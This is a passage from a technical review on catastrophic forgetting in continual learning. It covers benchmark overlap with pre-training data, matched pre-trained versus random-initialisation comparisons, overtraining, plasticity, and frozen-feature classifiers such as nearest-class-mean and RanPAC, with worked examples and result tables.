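OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so outside researchers cannot count the concepts in it. Korte and colleagues point out that when a corpus is undisclosed, researchers can describe the training they add but not the data used to pre-train the model.

Concept counts are strongly correlated across the public image-text datasets, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97, and more than two thirds of the concepts in each dataset are very rare. Private collections from the web probably have similar gaps, though this evidence is indirect. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag!, a dataset of about 130,000 photographs covering 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M. They looked for pictures posted after January 2023 to reduce overlap with older training sets.

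OpenAI's ViT-B/16 CLIP scores 37.9% on this dataset and 68.3% on ImageNet. Some of that difference would probably remain even with plentiful data, because many of the rare classes look alike. But better data and larger models have narrowed the gap considerably. A model with the same architecture, trained on a more carefully filtered web collection, reaches 56.6% on this dataset. A larger model trained on filtered data reaches 71.9%, and 83.4% on ImageNet.

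### Continual-learning benchmarks built from familiar classes

For models pre-trained on labelled images, overlap is easier to establish because the classes have names. ImageNet-21k, a common pre-training set, has about 21,000 classes, including the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet. It also covers the everyday categories in CIFAR-100, such as apples, bicycles and wolves. ImageNet-R shows 200 of the standard ImageNet classes as paintings, toys and other renditions.

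A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has already learned from labelled pictures of wolves before a class-incremental sequence introduces them at, say, its fifth step. It therefore does not need to learn what a wolf looks like, but it still has to attach a new output to features that already separate wolves from other animals. It must also adapt to tiny images in CIFAR-100 and to unfamiliar styles in ImageNet-R.

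Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, call this an information leak and refuse to use such models, or CLIP, in their experiments. Practitioners have good reason to choose a model that already knows their classes, but a benchmark that uses one does not test whether the model can learn new classes. A company whose product is new to the model cannot count on the same results.

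The usual remedy is to repeat the pre-training without the overlapping classes. *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) introduced a network trained on 611 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its developers removed the other 389 by hand because they were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Kim, Xiao and colleagues used the same network.

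With this network, the prompt-pool method that Wang and colleagues had developed on ImageNet-21k averaged only 60.5% over five task sequences. Kim and colleagues attribute this weak result to the removal of the overlap. But the new network was also trained on far fewer classes overall, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing the overlap from the effect of training on fewer classes.

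*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) offers a closer comparison, reporting results for one method and one architecture with both versions of the pre-training. It also reports the accuracy from training on all classes at once, as a ceiling. All figures are final accuracies in per cent.

| Benchmark | 611 classes: in sequence | 611 classes: all at once | 1,000 classes: in sequence | 1,000 classes: all at once |
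|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five tasks | 92.3 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 76.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, five tasks | 68.6 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 85.6 |

Restoring the 389 classes adds 15 points on Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures are small copies of ImageNet pictures, and 6 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy from training on everything at once hardly changes, but the gap between it and training in sequence shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.2. Someone who saw only the results with full ImageNet might conclude that the method had nearly solved the problem of learning in sequence. Part of the improvement could come from having more classes in general. Testing this would require removing 389 unrelated classes instead and comparing the results.

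Pre-training still helps without the overlap. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) reports that using the 611-class network instead of no pre-training raised the averages of two established methods, DER++ from 46.9% to 66.9% and PASS from 32.4% to 68.3%.

Choosing which classes to remove also takes judgement. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, while ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds, and someone must decide how many of them are too similar. Filtering by label also misses other things in the pictures. For example, CIFAR-100 has classes for men and women, and ImageNet's photographs of fish often include the angler. The 389-class list is not public. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) includes additional experiments on ImageNet-R, for which the researchers had to request the list from its creators. Because the list targets CIFAR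 and Tiny-ImageNet, the remaining 611 classes probably still include some from ImageNet-R.

### Choosing tasks that a model is unlikely to know

Researchers can rarely repeat the pre-training of large language and multimodal models, but they can choose less familiar tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier study for testing a model on datasets two to seven years older than the model. They selected the five tasks in their own benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), for recent release, low zero-shot accuracy and the low probability that the model assigns to the correct answers. The last two columns give the zero-shot accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model that takes images and text, when it answers directly and when it reasons first.

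| Task | Content | Release | Direct (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBookVQA | Symptoms and surgery | June 2025 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| Navigation | Shortest routes, as a list of directions | October 2025 | 3.3 | 20.8 |
| We-Math2.0 | Mostly geometry | August 2025 | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| Puzzle | Jigsaws | October 2025 | 36.0 | 24.8 |
| FinMME | Financial charts | May 2025 | 41.6 | 39.0 |

The measure of improbability is the negative log-likelihood. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. Luo and colleagues give the model the question and the correct answer up to a certain token, and record the probability it assigns to the correct next one. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the score is

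NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L

Suppose the correct answer is "up, right, right" and each direction is one token, ignoring the commas. If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.34. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, it is (2.30 + 1.61 + 0.69) / 3 = 1.53. A higher score means the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Dividing by L keeps long answers from scoring higher just because they are long.

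One reason familiar tasks can make forgetting look mild is that training adds little accuracy that could later be lost. If a model starts at 85% on a task, reaches 90% with training and later returns to its original behaviour, its measured forgetting is 5 points. If it starts at 10%, reaches 75% and then returns to its original behaviour, its measured forgetting is 65 points, although in both cases it has lost everything that the training added.

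The second reason is that familiar answers lead to smaller updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on a correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token, so it is nine times larger at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.9. Training on a sequence of familiar tasks may therefore change the weights less, which also protects earlier tasks. On MRCL, both supervised fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning led to substantial forgetting.

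None of the three criteria proves that a task is new to the model. The technical report on Qwen3-VL dates from November 2025, after the release of all five datasets, and MedBookVQA draws on open-access books that may have been online for longer. A high negative log-likelihood can mean that a question is hard or that the answer has an unusual format. A model that assigns equal probability to four options has a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, whether or not it has seen the subject. Luo and colleagues use a fixed protocol for each task to limit the effects of format, and treat the likelihood as evidence that complements release dates and zero-shot accuracy.

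Choosing tasks with low zero-shot accuracy also has a drawback. A model that starts at 3% on Navigation has almost no zero-shot ability to lose on that task, so MRCL's tasks are better suited to measuring forgetting of newly learned tasks than loss of original abilities. To measure that loss, Luo and colleagues tested the trained models on ten other benchmarks, including established ones for reading documents and solving mathematical problems.

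## Matched comparisons: pre-trained against random starting weights

Even when the tasks are new to a model, a low forgetting score does not show that pre-training was the cause, because pre-trained networks often differ from randomly initialised ones in other ways. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a pre-trained transformer on one group of datasets and a smaller convolutional network, trained from scratch, on another. By the paper's own account, this does not isolate the effect of pre-training. In a matched comparison, researchers train the same network twice, on the same tasks with the same settings, and change only the starting weights.

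### Tasks in sequence from two starting points

Mehta and colleagues compared pre-trained and random starting weights in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and DistilBERT, a text network with 66 million parameters. They fine-tuned both versions of each network on task-incremental sequences and averaged the results over five random task orders. Before pre-training the image network, they removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-100.

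The table shows results for plain sequential fine-tuning. "Learned" is the mean accuracy just after training on each task, in per cent, and "forgotten" is the mean forgetting, in points.

| Tasks | Random: learned | Random: forgotten | Pre-trained: learned | Pre-trained: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five varied image datasets | 85.2 | 51.5 | 95.5 | 38.3 |
| Five groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes | 66.4 | 23.7 | 93.4 | 7.1 |
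| Twenty groups of five CIFAR-100 classes | 78.0 | 39.1 | 95.8 | 13.8 |
| Five varied text datasets | 73.6 | 36.7 | 77.7 | 16.7 |
| Five pairs of Yahoo question topics | 94.2 | 26.4 | 95.2 | 9.5 |

The pre-trained copy learned more and forgot less in every row. The Yahoo topics give the cleanest comparison because both copies reached almost the same accuracy on each task before any forgetting. On the ten-class CIFAR-100 groups, the pre-trained copy was already 27 points more accurate at that point, so some of the difference in forgetting might come from how well each copy had learned the tasks.

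Pre-training helps less when the tasks are more varied. It removed 70% of the forgetting on the ten-class groups, which all contain small photographs of everyday things, but only a quarter on the five varied image datasets, which include house numbers, clothing and letters.

On the varied text datasets, the pre-trained model forgot 16.7 points with plain fine-tuning, while the randomly initialized model forgot 21.6 even with replay of one stored example per class. On the varied image datasets, the pre-trained model forgot more, at 38.3 points against 35.0 for the random start with replay. Pre-training can therefore reduce forgetting more than replay does, but this depends on the tasks. Combining the two also worked well on the varied images, where replay cut the pre-trained model's forgetting to 24.2 points. On the ten-class groups, replay made no difference to the pre-trained model, which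 led Mehta and colleagues to question whether such benchmarks are still useful for studying forgetting in pre-trained models.

### The forgetting frontier

A single forgetting score depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and so the balance between learning and forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, addressed this by drawing a "forgetting frontier". They trained a model on task A and then on task B at many learning rates, and recorded its accuracy on both tasks at many steps. The frontier joins the best of these points, showing the highest accuracy the model can reach on B for each accuracy it keeps on A. One model is better than another if its frontier lies further out, whatever learning rate each needs.

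The main test split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes. Task A had aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and task B had dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. All the models tested were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5 points on A while learning B. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a point. In an earlier study, a ResNet-18 lost close to 40 points on such splits with no protection against forgetting, and 5 with replay.

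The pre-trained networks were also more accurate on task A, which could by itself explain why they forgot less of it. To rule this out, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning pre-trained ResNets on A once they matched the accuracy of the same ResNets trained from scratch. The pre-trained networks still forgot less. The shorter training on A probably doesn't explain this, because in a separate test the frontier of pre-trained models hardly moved when training on A lasted ten times longer than necessary. This result resolves the doubt that unequal accuracies had left about Mehta and colleagues' image results.

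Larger networks had a better frontier after pre-training, but size made almost no difference in networks trained from scratch. This finding covers only ResNets, because the transformers learned too poorly without pre-training. One transformer exceeded 98% accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes after pre-training but could not get above 75% from scratch.

The main test, on CIFAR-10, was easy because ImageNet-21k covers its classes. Ramasesh and colleagues also ran two-task sequences on six other datasets and fitted a power law to the improvement with model size. For transformers, the exponent was −0.99 on flowers and −0.31 on house numbers, whose digits are unlike anything in ImageNet-21k, so a model ten times as large would make about a tenth as many errors on flowers but about half as many on house numbers.

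### Model size in later tests

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their largest model had fewer than 350 million parameters, but their basic result has held up. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares robot-control models that share an architecture and differ only in their amount of pre-training, and identifies pre-training as a key influence on forgetting.

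Mehta and colleagues' conclusion that larger text models forget less has held up less well, and their own early results were already mixed. On five text tasks, forgetting fell from 16.7 points for DistilBERT to 13.6 for BERT-base and 10.2 for BERT-Large, which has 336 million parameters. On a harder sequence of 15 tasks, however, forgetting under plain fine-tuning rose with size, from 18.8 to 19.2 and 23.4. The larger models also learned more, so they still finished with higher accuracy.

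A random start is no longer a sensible control when models have billions of parameters, because a language model with random weights could hardly learn to answer science questions from a fine-tuning dataset alone. Researchers instead compare pre-trained models of different sizes. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger ones started with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy on science questions came with a substantial loss on earlier benchmarks. *CapTrack* (2026) tested many separate abilities after several kinds of training and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Luo and others (not the team behind MRCL) in which forgetting grew with size.

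Some apparent benefits of size may come from how researchers set up the comparison. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), loss rose by only about 0.1 nats in models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, meaning the probability of a typical correct token fell by about 10%. But every model had received the same amount of new text, which is little training for a large model. After longer training, the large models forgot too, and the paper describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent".

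Ramasesh and colleagues measured how much performance on task A a model loses while it learns task B. The newer language-model studies instead measure how much it loses of the abilities it had before learning either task.

### What a random start cannot lose

A comparison with random weights cannot show how much pre-trained ability later training removes, because a randomly initialised network has no earlier ability to lose. The pre-trained network's forgetting score can be nearly perfect even when the network loses much of the ability it gained in pre-training.

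Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer without Forgetting*, tested whether a pre-trained network keeps its original features during later training. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, then trained it on CIFAR-100 as a sequence of tasks, with replay. During this training, they classified the Tiny ImageNet pictures again, using each picture's nearest neighbours among the network's features. Accuracy fell steadily from task to task. This test needs no output layer, so the decline was in the features themselves. The pre-trained network still drifted from its starting point, but less than a randomly initialised one did.

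Boschini and colleagues argue that this drift also harms later tasks, because each new task starts from pre-trained features that earlier tasks have already altered. They used distillation to keep selected features close to those of the original network, which raised class-incremental accuracy by 4.8 points on average over competing methods. The size of this gain suggests that pre-training provides more than a good starting point.

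### Overtraining

Ramasesh and colleagues found that more pre-training protects better against forgetting, and that longer pre-training never made the frontier worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for a small language model. Springer and colleagues took copies of OLMo-1B that its developers had saved at different points in pre-training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pre-training always scored better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. Its performance had fallen to the level of a copy with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining".

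They saw no such effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is weak evidence that larger models avoid the effect, because this is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the small model.

The saved copies also differed in their final learning rate, which developers usually lower as pre-training goes on. Springer and colleagues therefore pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pre-trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower fine-tuning rate could limit the damage, but sometimes only because the model learned the new task less well.

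A simple linear network shows how extra training can backfire. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also adds weights that noise can disturb. With d inputs and noise of variance γ² in each weight, this adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, so the net change is

change in loss after noise = (2dγ² − σ) × σ

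Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 then changes the loss by −3, a large improvement, while learning a pattern of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, learning the weak pattern would have lowered the loss, which is why the undisturbed model keeps improving while the disturbed one gets worse.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens, may make models more fragile. The 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 had a constant learning rate for most of its pre-training, and its sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that time. When the rate came down at the end, both its sensitivity and its forgetting after fine-tuning jumped. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Their explanation also has to account for Springer and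 colleagues' small models, which all ended at a rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens, although the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

Forgetting depends on how a model is pre-trained as well as how much. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Springer's, compared models pre-trained on the same data with different optimisers. One optimiser, SAM, favours weights that still work well after small changes. In a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 after standard pre-training and by 0.1 after SAM, for the same performance on code. The SAM models were often slightly worse before fine-tuning. In a 1-billion-parameter model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, using SAM only for a final 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting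 after mathematical training by 31%.

The overtraining studies mostly measure how much a model loses of its original abilities, while Ramasesh and colleagues measured the loss of a task learned afterwards, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to.

### Loss of plasticity

A model can also become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues (2024), among others, showed that image networks gradually lose plasticity when training continues on new data for many rounds. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting the parts of the network that contribute least, giving them fresh random weights. These help the network keep learning, a benefit that the original random weights lose over long training.

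Mehta and colleagues' results show no such harm from pre-training. Their pre-trained networks learned each new task better than the randomly initialized ones did. But their longest sequence had 20 tasks, too few to show a slow decline.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested how weight decay during pre-training affects later learning. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. Han and colleagues pre-trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Stronger decay gave better results after fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 0.3 gave the best average on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Each model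 learned only one task from its pre-trained state, so the study doesn't show whether the ability to learn survives a long sequence of tasks.

### Prior knowledge that misleads

Pre-training can also teach a model something that is wrong for the new task. *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues, 2025) shows this clearly in cosmology, because the researchers knew exactly what the pre-training data left out. They trained small networks to infer a simulated universe's properties from how its matter clumps together. They pre-trained the networks on 22,000 simulations of the standard model of cosmology, in which neutrinos have no mass, then fine-tuned them on a much smaller set in which neutrinos have mass. The control was a network trained only on the smaller set.

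With the usual statistic for clumping, pre-training reduced the number of new simulations needed for a given total error almost tenfold. With a second statistic, which responds more strongly to neutrino mass, total error still fell, but when new simulations were scarce, the estimates of neutrino mass and of σ₈, the overall strength of clumping, were worse than the control's. Massive neutrinos and a lower σ₈ both reduce clumping at small scales. During pre-training, the network had learned to attribute every such reduction to a change in σ₈, and it then had to unlearn this. Freezing the pre-trained network and training a new one on its features gave worse results, and with the second statistic even the total error was higher than the control's.

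Pre-training on imperfect data can still help. *FastPM* (2026) pre-trained on approximate simulations, which take little compute, and needed only 5–15% as many compute-intensive ones to reach the same accuracy. The approximate simulations leave out the physics of ordinary matter such as gas, but pre-training on them still reduced total computation about fivefold when the target simulations included that physics. In the neutrino study, pre-training did harm because a new cause had nearly the same effect as one the network had already learned.

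### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the idea of a separate training phase. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that "all learning is continual" and that only recent AI research has made it necessary to say so. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs continual updating. In their view, a fixed dataset cannot replace learning from experience, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton estimates that large language models account for about a quarter of intelligence.

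Researchers who start from pre-trained models can accept that learning must continue and still object to starting from random weights. Mehta and colleagues concluded that the field should work on better general-purpose starting weights as well as on preventing forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues recommend large models and diverse pre-training data where these are available. Both base this advice on direct comparisons in which the same network did better on the same tasks with pre-training. The neutrino study supports Sutton's point that prior knowledge needs correcting, but its fine-tuned network usually had a lower total error than the one that started from random weights.

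Results on sequences of five or twenty tasks are weak evidence about an agent that learns for years, which is the case Sutton cares about. He also describes catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That claim needs separate evidence, because resetting the least useful parts of a network helps it keep learning but does not stop new training from overwriting the parts that hold old knowledge.

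## Frozen-model experiments: learning new classes without changing the model

Freezing a pre-trained model's weights and expanding only the classifier prevents the model's features from drifting. These experiments measure how useful the original features are for new classes. They can't show how further training damages a model, but they give a baseline that any method of further training should beat. Most are class-incremental and use the ViT-B/16 vision transformer, which has about 86 million weights and was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Some use a version further trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes.

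### The nearest-class-mean rule

Let h(x) be the features that the frozen model computes for an image x. The nearest-class-mean rule stores one average for each class k, taken over its n training images:

μ_k = (1/n) × Σ h(x)

A new image goes to the class with the smallest distance ‖h(x) − μ_k‖, though some versions use cosine similarity instead. There is no need to keep the images. When another image of class k arrives, n goes up by one and the average moves a little towards the new features:

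μ_k ← μ_k + (h(x) − μ_k) / n

Suppose each picture's features are just two numbers. After two cat pictures with features (2, 6) and (4, 8), the cat average is (3, 7). A third cat picture at (3, 4) moves the average a third of the way toward it, to (3, 6). The dog average is (7, 6). A new cat picture at (4, 4) lies 2.2 from the cat average and 3.6 from the dog average, so the rule classifies it correctly. Then a car class is added, with an average of (5, 3). The same cat picture lies only 1.4 from the car average, so the rule now mislabels it as a car.

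Accuracy on cats has dropped, but the cat average is still (3, 6), and the rule would have made the same mistake if it had learned all three classes together. The rule cannot forget, in the sense that its final accuracy is the same for every order of the data and every division into tasks. As *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (Bayle, Mermillod and French, 2025) points out, this is because the averages do not interact.

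Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, tested the rule on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. It finished at 83.70% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for sequential fine-tuning of the same transformer and 90.9% for training on all the classes at once. Only two of the methods they compared did better. L2P, the prompt-pool method of Wang and colleagues, reached 83.8%, or 86.3% with 50 stored images per class, and DER++, a replay method, reached 83.9% with the same number of stored images. The rule did less well on ImageNet-R, where it reached 55.6% against 61.6% for L2P. *Episodic looking* (2026) still describes it as competitive on some class-incremental tasks.

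A classifier trained on top of a frozen model can still forget. When Janson and colleagues trained an ordinary linear output layer on the same frozen features, one task after another, it finished at 17.7%. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, got 83.1% from a similar layer. A likely reason is that they left the classes of other tasks out of the loss during training, so learning new classes did not lower the scores of old ones.

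### RanPAC: better use of the same features

The nearest-class-mean rule ignores how features vary together. Suppose class A has training images with features (0, 1) and (4, 5), and class B has images with features (4, 3) and (8, 7). The second number is one higher than the first in class A and one lower in class B. A new image at (5, 6) fits the pattern of A, but it lies 4.2 from A's average and only 1.4 from B's, so the rule assigns it to B.

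McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, correct for such patterns while still storing only sums. Their classifier works in three steps:

1. **Random projection.** Multiply the 768 features f by a matrix W of random numbers to get 10,000 new ones, then apply a nonlinear function φ, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero: h = φ(Wᵀf). W stays fixed from the start and needs no training.
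2. **Accumulation.** Add up G = Σ h hᵀ over all training images, and c_k = Σ h over those of each class k. The matrix G records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. These are the "second-order statistics".
3. **Ridge regression.** Give each class the score s_k = hᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹c_k and choose the highest. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that keeps the weights of the classifier from growing too large.

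In the example, without the random projection and with λ = 0, the sums are

G = [[96, 88], [88, 84]], c_A = (4, 6), c_B = (12, 10)

Multiplying by the inverse of G gives the weights (−0.6, 0.7) for class A and (0.4, −0.3) for class B. The image at (5, 6) scores −3.0 + 4.2 = 1.2 for A and 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 for B, so it is now correctly classified as A.

Ridge regression finds the linear classifier whose scores come closest, in squared error, to 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, with a penalty of λ times the squared weights. The solution depends on the training images only through G and the c_k, which are sums over images, so the order of the images doesn't matter. For a given λ, the final classifier is the same as one trained on all the data at once. However, the algorithm chooses λ again by cross-validation after each task, which may make the result depend slightly on order.

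The random numbers help only because of the nonlinear function, which lets each new number respond to a combination of features, such as two that are high together. A linear classifier can then use that combination. McDonnell and colleagues found that without the nonlinear function, 10,000 projected features did no better than the original 768.

The table gives final accuracies in per cent. The last row is a ceiling from ordinary training without a sequence.

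| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 83.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 | 37.7 |
| Ridge regression on the original features | 87.0 | 67.6 | 86.8 | 62.2 |
| Ridge regression after random projection | 89.0 | 71.8 | 88.7 | 66.0 |
| Full RanPAC, with adaptation on the first task | 92.2 | 77.9 | 90.3 | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on all classes at once | 93.8 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 86.9 |

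On Cars, ridge regression scores 24.5 points higher than the nearest-class-mean rule with the same features. A low score from the nearest-class-mean rule is therefore weak evidence that the features lack the necessary information.

One drawback of the method is the size of G. With 10,000 projected features, G has 100 million entries, more than the transformer has weights. The method can also fail when λ is badly chosen. *Read Between the Layers* (Ahrens, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023) tested RanPAC in a setting where the learner sees each image only once and cannot tune λ. With λ at 0 or 1, accuracy was 88.7% on CIFAR-100 but 0.6% on Cars. Dataset size probably explains the difference. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, but Cars has only 8,144, too few to determine 10,000 weights per class, so the result on Cars depends heavily on λ. *LoRanPAC*, a later variant, aims to give the approach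 a firmer theoretical basis, because strong methods without guarantees are prone to unexpected failures.

### Prompt-based methods

Several methods train prompts for a frozen transformer. L2P picks prompts from a pool for each image. DualPrompt has one set of prompts shared by all tasks and another set for each task. CODA-Prompt blends its prompts using weights that depend on the image, and it learns how to blend them at the same time as it learns the prompts. All three methods are meant to use different prompts for images from different tasks, so that new learning does not overwrite old learning.

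Thede and colleagues found that L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt choose nearly the same prompts for every image after training. They measured how similar the prompts chosen for different test images were, on a scale where 100 means that every image gets the same prompt. The scores were below 30 before training. After training on CIFAR-100, they were 97 for L2P, 93 for DualPrompt and 99.8 for CODA-Prompt.

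Thede and colleagues then removed the selection step from L2P, so that all images shared the same prompts. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 68.4% to 69.4% on ImageNet-R. These gains are within the variation between runs, but the results give no evidence that selection helps. When they instead tried to improve selection by using a model already trained on all the tasks to guide it, CODA-Prompt's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 86.2% to 79.8%. They attribute this drop to more forgetting, because specialised prompts overfitted to the latest task.

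A single prompt of 768 trainable numbers, called OnlyPrompt, averaged 69.4% over nine datasets. Three methods with 60 to 330 times as many trainable numbers averaged less: L2P 65.8%, DualPrompt 64.6% and CODA-Prompt 66.3%. A newer method, HiDe-Prompt, matched OnlyPrompt but did not beat it. *One-Prompt Strikes Back* (2025) cites similar evidence that one shared prompt can do as well as separate prompts for each task.

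With five prompt vectors, OnlyPrompt beat a linear classifier on the unchanged features by 4 points on CIFAR-100, 6 on ImageNet-R and 10 on Cars, but gained nothing on OmniBenchmark, a broad collection of everyday and natural categories. Thede and colleagues think the key factor is the small number of trainable values. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, about 190 to 19,000 trainable values worked well. The model adapted too little with fewer and forgot too much with more.

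Even so, the nearest-class-mean rule beat OnlyPrompt on birds, 85.1% to 81.4%. Classifiers trained by gradient descent were better at distinguishing birds within one task but worse at distinguishing similar birds from different tasks, because they were biased towards recent classes.

### Classes that the features do not distinguish

Every classifier on a frozen model works only from the features h(x), so it must give two images with the same features the same answer, however many labelled examples it was trained on. If the features of two classes overlap completely, no classifier can do better than guess between them.

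Bayle and colleagues built an example in which this happens almost perfectly. They generated 50,000 small images of random noise and one fixed random pattern. They labelled each image by multiplying its pixel values by the matching values in the pattern, adding up the products and checking whether the total was positive or negative. A flat boundary, or hyperplane, therefore separates the two classes. A convolutional network trained on the raw pixels classified about 80% of new images correctly. A two-layer network trained on the features of a ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. All the training data were available throughout, so forgetting did not cause the poor result.

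ImageNet training did not require the ResNet to preserve the exact values of random pixels. The experiment shows that frozen features can lose information needed for a new task, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because sorting noise in this way is not a practical task.

Scores on more realistic images vary widely. In *Adapt before Continual Learning*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that a frozen ViT-B/16 using class averages scores 86.7% on CUB-200 and 81.3% on CIFAR-100, but 54.6% on ImageNet-R, 53.6% on ObjectNet (household objects from unusual angles) and 49.4% on ImageNet-A. They interpret low scores as a sign that the images are far from the pre-training data, but the images may simply be difficult. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong, and even a transformer fine-tuned on all its classes at once reaches only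 70.8%.

Comparing a good frozen classifier with full fine-tuning is more informative. Ahrens and colleagues did this for deepfake detection, where knowing the type of object in the picture helps little. Classifying by class averages was right 57.6% of the time, barely better than guessing between real and fake. Ridge regression on the model's final features raised this to 77.7%, and full fine-tuning on all the data reached 92.9%.

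Much of that gap came from using only the final layer. When Ahrens and colleagues joined the features of the last six layers, ridge regression reached 86.7% on deepfakes without changing the model. On Cars, the extra layers raised accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6%, compared with 83.7% for full fine-tuning in their experiments. Earlier layers seem to keep details of texture and shape that the final layer discards. A gap of 5 or 6 points remains on each dataset, and closing it probably requires changing the model.

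### Adapting once before freezing

A compromise is to train the model on the first task only, then freeze it. The features can then adapt to the new kind of image, and later tasks cannot overwrite them. RanPAC does this by training a small number of added parameters on the first task. In the table above, this step adds 3 points on CIFAR-100, 6 on ImageNet-R and 11.5 on Cars. It adds only 2 on DomainNet, where each task shows the same classes in a different style, such as photographs or sketches, so the first task is not representative of the rest.

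Lu and colleagues compared never adapting the model, adapting it only on the first task, and adapting it before every task, which is their proposed method, ACL. All three policies used a classifier based on class averages. Each dataset had 200 classes in 20 tasks, so the first task contained only ten classes.

| Training of the model | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 49.2 |
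| First task only, all weights | 64.2 | 50.4 |
| First task only, prompts in every layer | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| First task only, rescaling and shifting the features | 67.8 | 47.9 |
| Before every task (ACL) | 72.3 | 55.2 |

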